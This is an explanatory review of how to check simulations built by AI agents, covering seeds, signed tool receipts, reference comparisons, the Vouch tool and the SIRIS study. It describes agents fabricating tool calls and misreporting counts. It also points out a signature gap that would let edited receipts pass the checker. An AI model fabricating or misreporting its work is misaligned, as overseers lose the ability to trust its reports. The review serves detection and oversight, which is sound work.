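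Using the same seed for two versions of a plan doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose the manager drops the third task. If the program takes its random numbers from one stream, the fourth task now gets the number the third would have used, and every later draw shifts too. The two simulations then behave like unrelated ones. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, solve this by tying each random number to a particular case and step, so removing one case leaves the others' numbers unchanged.

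In the manager's project, dropping a task lowers the true failure rate from 15.0% to 9.9%. With 10,000 runs of each version, the estimated difference has a standard deviation of about 0.47 percentage points if the two versions use independent random numbers, and about 0.22 points if each remaining task uses the same random numbers in both.

A seed may not be enough to reproduce a run if a language model makes decisions inside the simulation. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a model's output can depend on which other requests the hardware processes at the same time, even when the software always picks the most likely token. Logging the model's replies solves this, because a rerun can reuse them instead of querying the model again.

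### Signed tool receipts

An agent may also cite a tool call that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, March 2026) proposes giving every call a signed receipt. The model requests a call, but the surrounding software carries it out and writes the receipt. The receipt lists an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some facts taken from the output, and the time. The software signs these fields with a secret key, so no one without the key can produce a valid signature for an invented receipt.

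The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the signing key. In its answer, it labels each factual claim by type, such as direct result or inference, and cites the identifier of the receipt that supports it. A checking program looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts. If the model claims 10,000 runs and the receipt records 200, the program flags the mismatch. The user sees the answer with a label showing how well the receipts support it.

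Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the receipt's signature, but the printed formula for the signature leaves out that number and the extracted facts. Someone who could edit stored receipts could therefore change "200" to "10,000" without detection, unless the checker also compared the receipt with the original output. Signing every field would fix this.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 constructed examples, 1,200 of which contained an inserted error. The system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, with false alarms on 4% of the clean examples. Basu acknowledges that inserted errors may be easier to spot than those models make on their own, so these rates don't show how well receipts would work in ordinary use.

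False alarms matter more when fabrication is rare. If 100 of 10,000 responses contained a fabricated call, a system with these rates would catch about 94 of them but also flag about 396 responses without one, so fewer than one in five flags would be correct.

A receipt proves only that a call took place. The simulation may still be wrong, and the tool may not even have done what the agent asked. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 commands that normally ask the user a question, with the input closed so that no one could answer. Eighteen (11.5%) returned a success code without doing what they were supposed to do. The rate would be lower for ordinary commands, since the researchers chose ones that ask questions. But a simulation script that asks whether to overwrite old results could fail this way, leaving the agent to read the old ones.

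Later designs record more about each call's outcome. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) distinguishes a call that never ran from one that ran and failed. It also signs the receipts outside the agent's process so that the agent can't access the signing key.

### Comparing a generated simulator with a reference

A program can run without an error message and still simulate the wrong thing. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026) gives an example from electronics. Two equal resistors divide a 5-volt supply, so the voltage between them should be 2.5 volts. If the circuit file leaves one end of the lower resistor unconnected, the simulator returns 5 volts and no error message. According to *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026), four earlier systems for generating simulation code treated a successful run as proof that the code was correct.

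That standard would have missed all 15 failed attempts in a study of factory simulations. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) gave an agent 18 tasks, from single machines to whole production lines. The agent built a valid simulation in 93 of 108 attempts. The other 15 simulations ran but gave wrong answers, and only a comparison with reference simulations was enough to catch all of them.

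Most failures were easier to see in a study of particle detectors, *Generating a simple silicon detector simulation with an open-weight large language model*. Bamber and Wong (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B to simulate a beam of electrons hitting a thin piece of silicon. The model had documentation, a syntax checker and the simulation software. After each run of 100,000 particles, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compared the energy they deposited with the energy deposited in a reference simulation. A p-value above 0.01 counted as a pass.

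Of 50 attempts, 21 produced simulations that passed the test and five produced simulations that failed it. Another 16 stopped because the model filled its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), often after looking up the same documentation repeatedly. Four ended in unresolved errors, and four ran but produced no test result. The test could detect small differences. It rejected one simulation that had the right mean and a spread that was off by only about 2%.

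Some of the 21 passes are duplicates, because attempts that produced identical input files gave identical results under the software's default seed. The workflow also returned a failed test's p-value to the model and allowed up to five tries, which can weaken the test. If a flawed simulation had a 20% chance of passing and each try used new random numbers, it would pass at least once in five tries about two-thirds of the time. The researchers had also used the same prompt to develop their tools, so the pass rate could be lower on new requests.

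### Why matching past data is not enough

If no reference simulation exists, a program can be tested on whether it reproduces past results, but it can pass while wrongly treating something that never varied in the past as fixed. One of the programs that Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tested simulated loan applications. Every applicant on record had taken exactly one day to complete a form, and the program used one day for everyone, ignoring the durations in its input. It reproduced the past results perfectly, but for a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, its answer was a day late.

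Vouch is a tool for deciding whether to trust a program's answer to a particular what-if question. It first checks that the program reproduces the recorded results exactly. It then makes the same kind of change to another case and checks that the output responds and that everything before the change stays the same. For the loan program, Vouch could add an hour to a different applicant's form and detect that the output didn't change.

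A more specific test is needed to check whether a program applies a changed probability. The records include the random number behind each past decision. Suppose an application took the first route because its number, 0.40, was below a probability of 0.50. If the probability falls to 0.30, the application must take the second route with the same number. In one test, six programs failed to apply such a change and predicted that an application would finish after about 13 hours, as it had in the past, when the correct answer was about 57.5 hours.

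The main test covered 62 programs written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 7,056 combinations of program and question.

| Check | Share of questions answered | Wrong answers released |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own check | 90.0% | 277 |
| Exact match with past results | 85.1% | 207 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Of the 277 wrong answers, 195 came after a change in probabilities, so matching past results is an especially weak test for random simulations. Vouch also withheld 7.1% of the correct answers. Its advantage over the check against past results came almost entirely from programs built on one of the three platforms. When the researchers added a worker to one team, no program could reproduce the results under the new rules, and Vouch withheld every answer.

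In the manager's project, a program with 0.30 written into its code would match past projects as long as every task in them had a 30% chance of delay. Changing the input to 60% would reveal the error, just as it would in tests that check only the answers. An overseer who can read the code can also find the cause there.

### Deciding whether a flaw matters

All simulators leave things out, and some omissions don't affect the decision. A simulator that underestimates the cost of two plans by the same amount still shows which is cheaper, but underestimating only one may make the wrong plan look cheaper. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell these cases apart.

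They inserted seven flaws, one at a time, into a simulator of the computer systems that run language models. In each problem, a model had to choose which of four designs would work best for a given workload. The problems came in 29 pairs. Within each pair, the flawed simulator ranked the same design first for both workloads, but the original simulator ranked that design first for only one of them. Thirteen models could read the simulator's code and results, and each tried every problem three times. The table shows how often six of them chose the right design after reviewing their first answer.

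| Model | Recommendation still right | Recommendation wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always following the simulator | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 93% | 86% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94% | 37% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82% | 45% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 99% | 0% | 49% |

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did well and made most of their mistakes by rejecting good recommendations. The other 11 models averaged 49 to 67%, little better than always following the simulator. About a quarter of the responses that identified the flaw still chose the wrong design.

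When told to inspect the code, GPT-5.6 Sol found the flaw in 166 of 174 responses, compared with 112 without that instruction. It gave the right answer on 59 of 87 bad recommendations, up from 34, but it also rejected more good ones, and its score on those fell from 76 to 60. An overseer who asks a model to look for flaws should therefore expect some false objections. Where possible, fixing the flaw and rerunning the simulation is a safer way to find out whether the flaw matters.

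The study covers one kind of system, so the high scores of the two best models may not carry over to simulations of epidemics or building projects. Hwang and colleagues also treat the original simulator as correct, although it is itself a simplification.

### Costs and stakes

Most automatic checks add little time or expense to the work they check. Basu's receipts added less than 15 milliseconds per response. Vouch needed an average of 1.54 extra program runs per question, while asking Claude Haiku to judge an answer cost about $0.004 and took 29 seconds. A rerun with the same seed takes as much computation as the original run, and running ten new seeds takes ten times as much. This is trivial for the manager's project but substantial for a simulation that takes hours.

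Checking a result can take far more work without good records. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) describes evaluators who spent hours tracing an error in one AI-written paper through code and logs, which took nearly as much effort as the original research. But detailed logs can contain private information, so *Actions with Receipts* (2026) recommends restricting access to them and limiting how long they are kept.

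For low-stakes uses, such as a classroom exercise or a rough first look at a plan, the software usually only needs to run the code, log the seed and show the inputs next to the result. If money depends on the result, the overseer should also rerun the code with the recorded seed and several new ones, and test the input that the decision depends on. Signed receipts are worth adding when an agent works unattended or when the person relying on the report doesn't control the logs.

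When a simulation informs a medical, safety or large engineering decision, the stakes justify building a second one independently and having an expert read the code. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had an agent rebuild a published simulation of a welding workshop in two different programs. The comparison exposed an error in the published version, which experts had built. After that error was corrected, all three versions agreed within 1%. However, two versions built by the same agent can share a misunderstanding. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in their study, because Claude models helped write both the reference simulator and many of the programs being tested.
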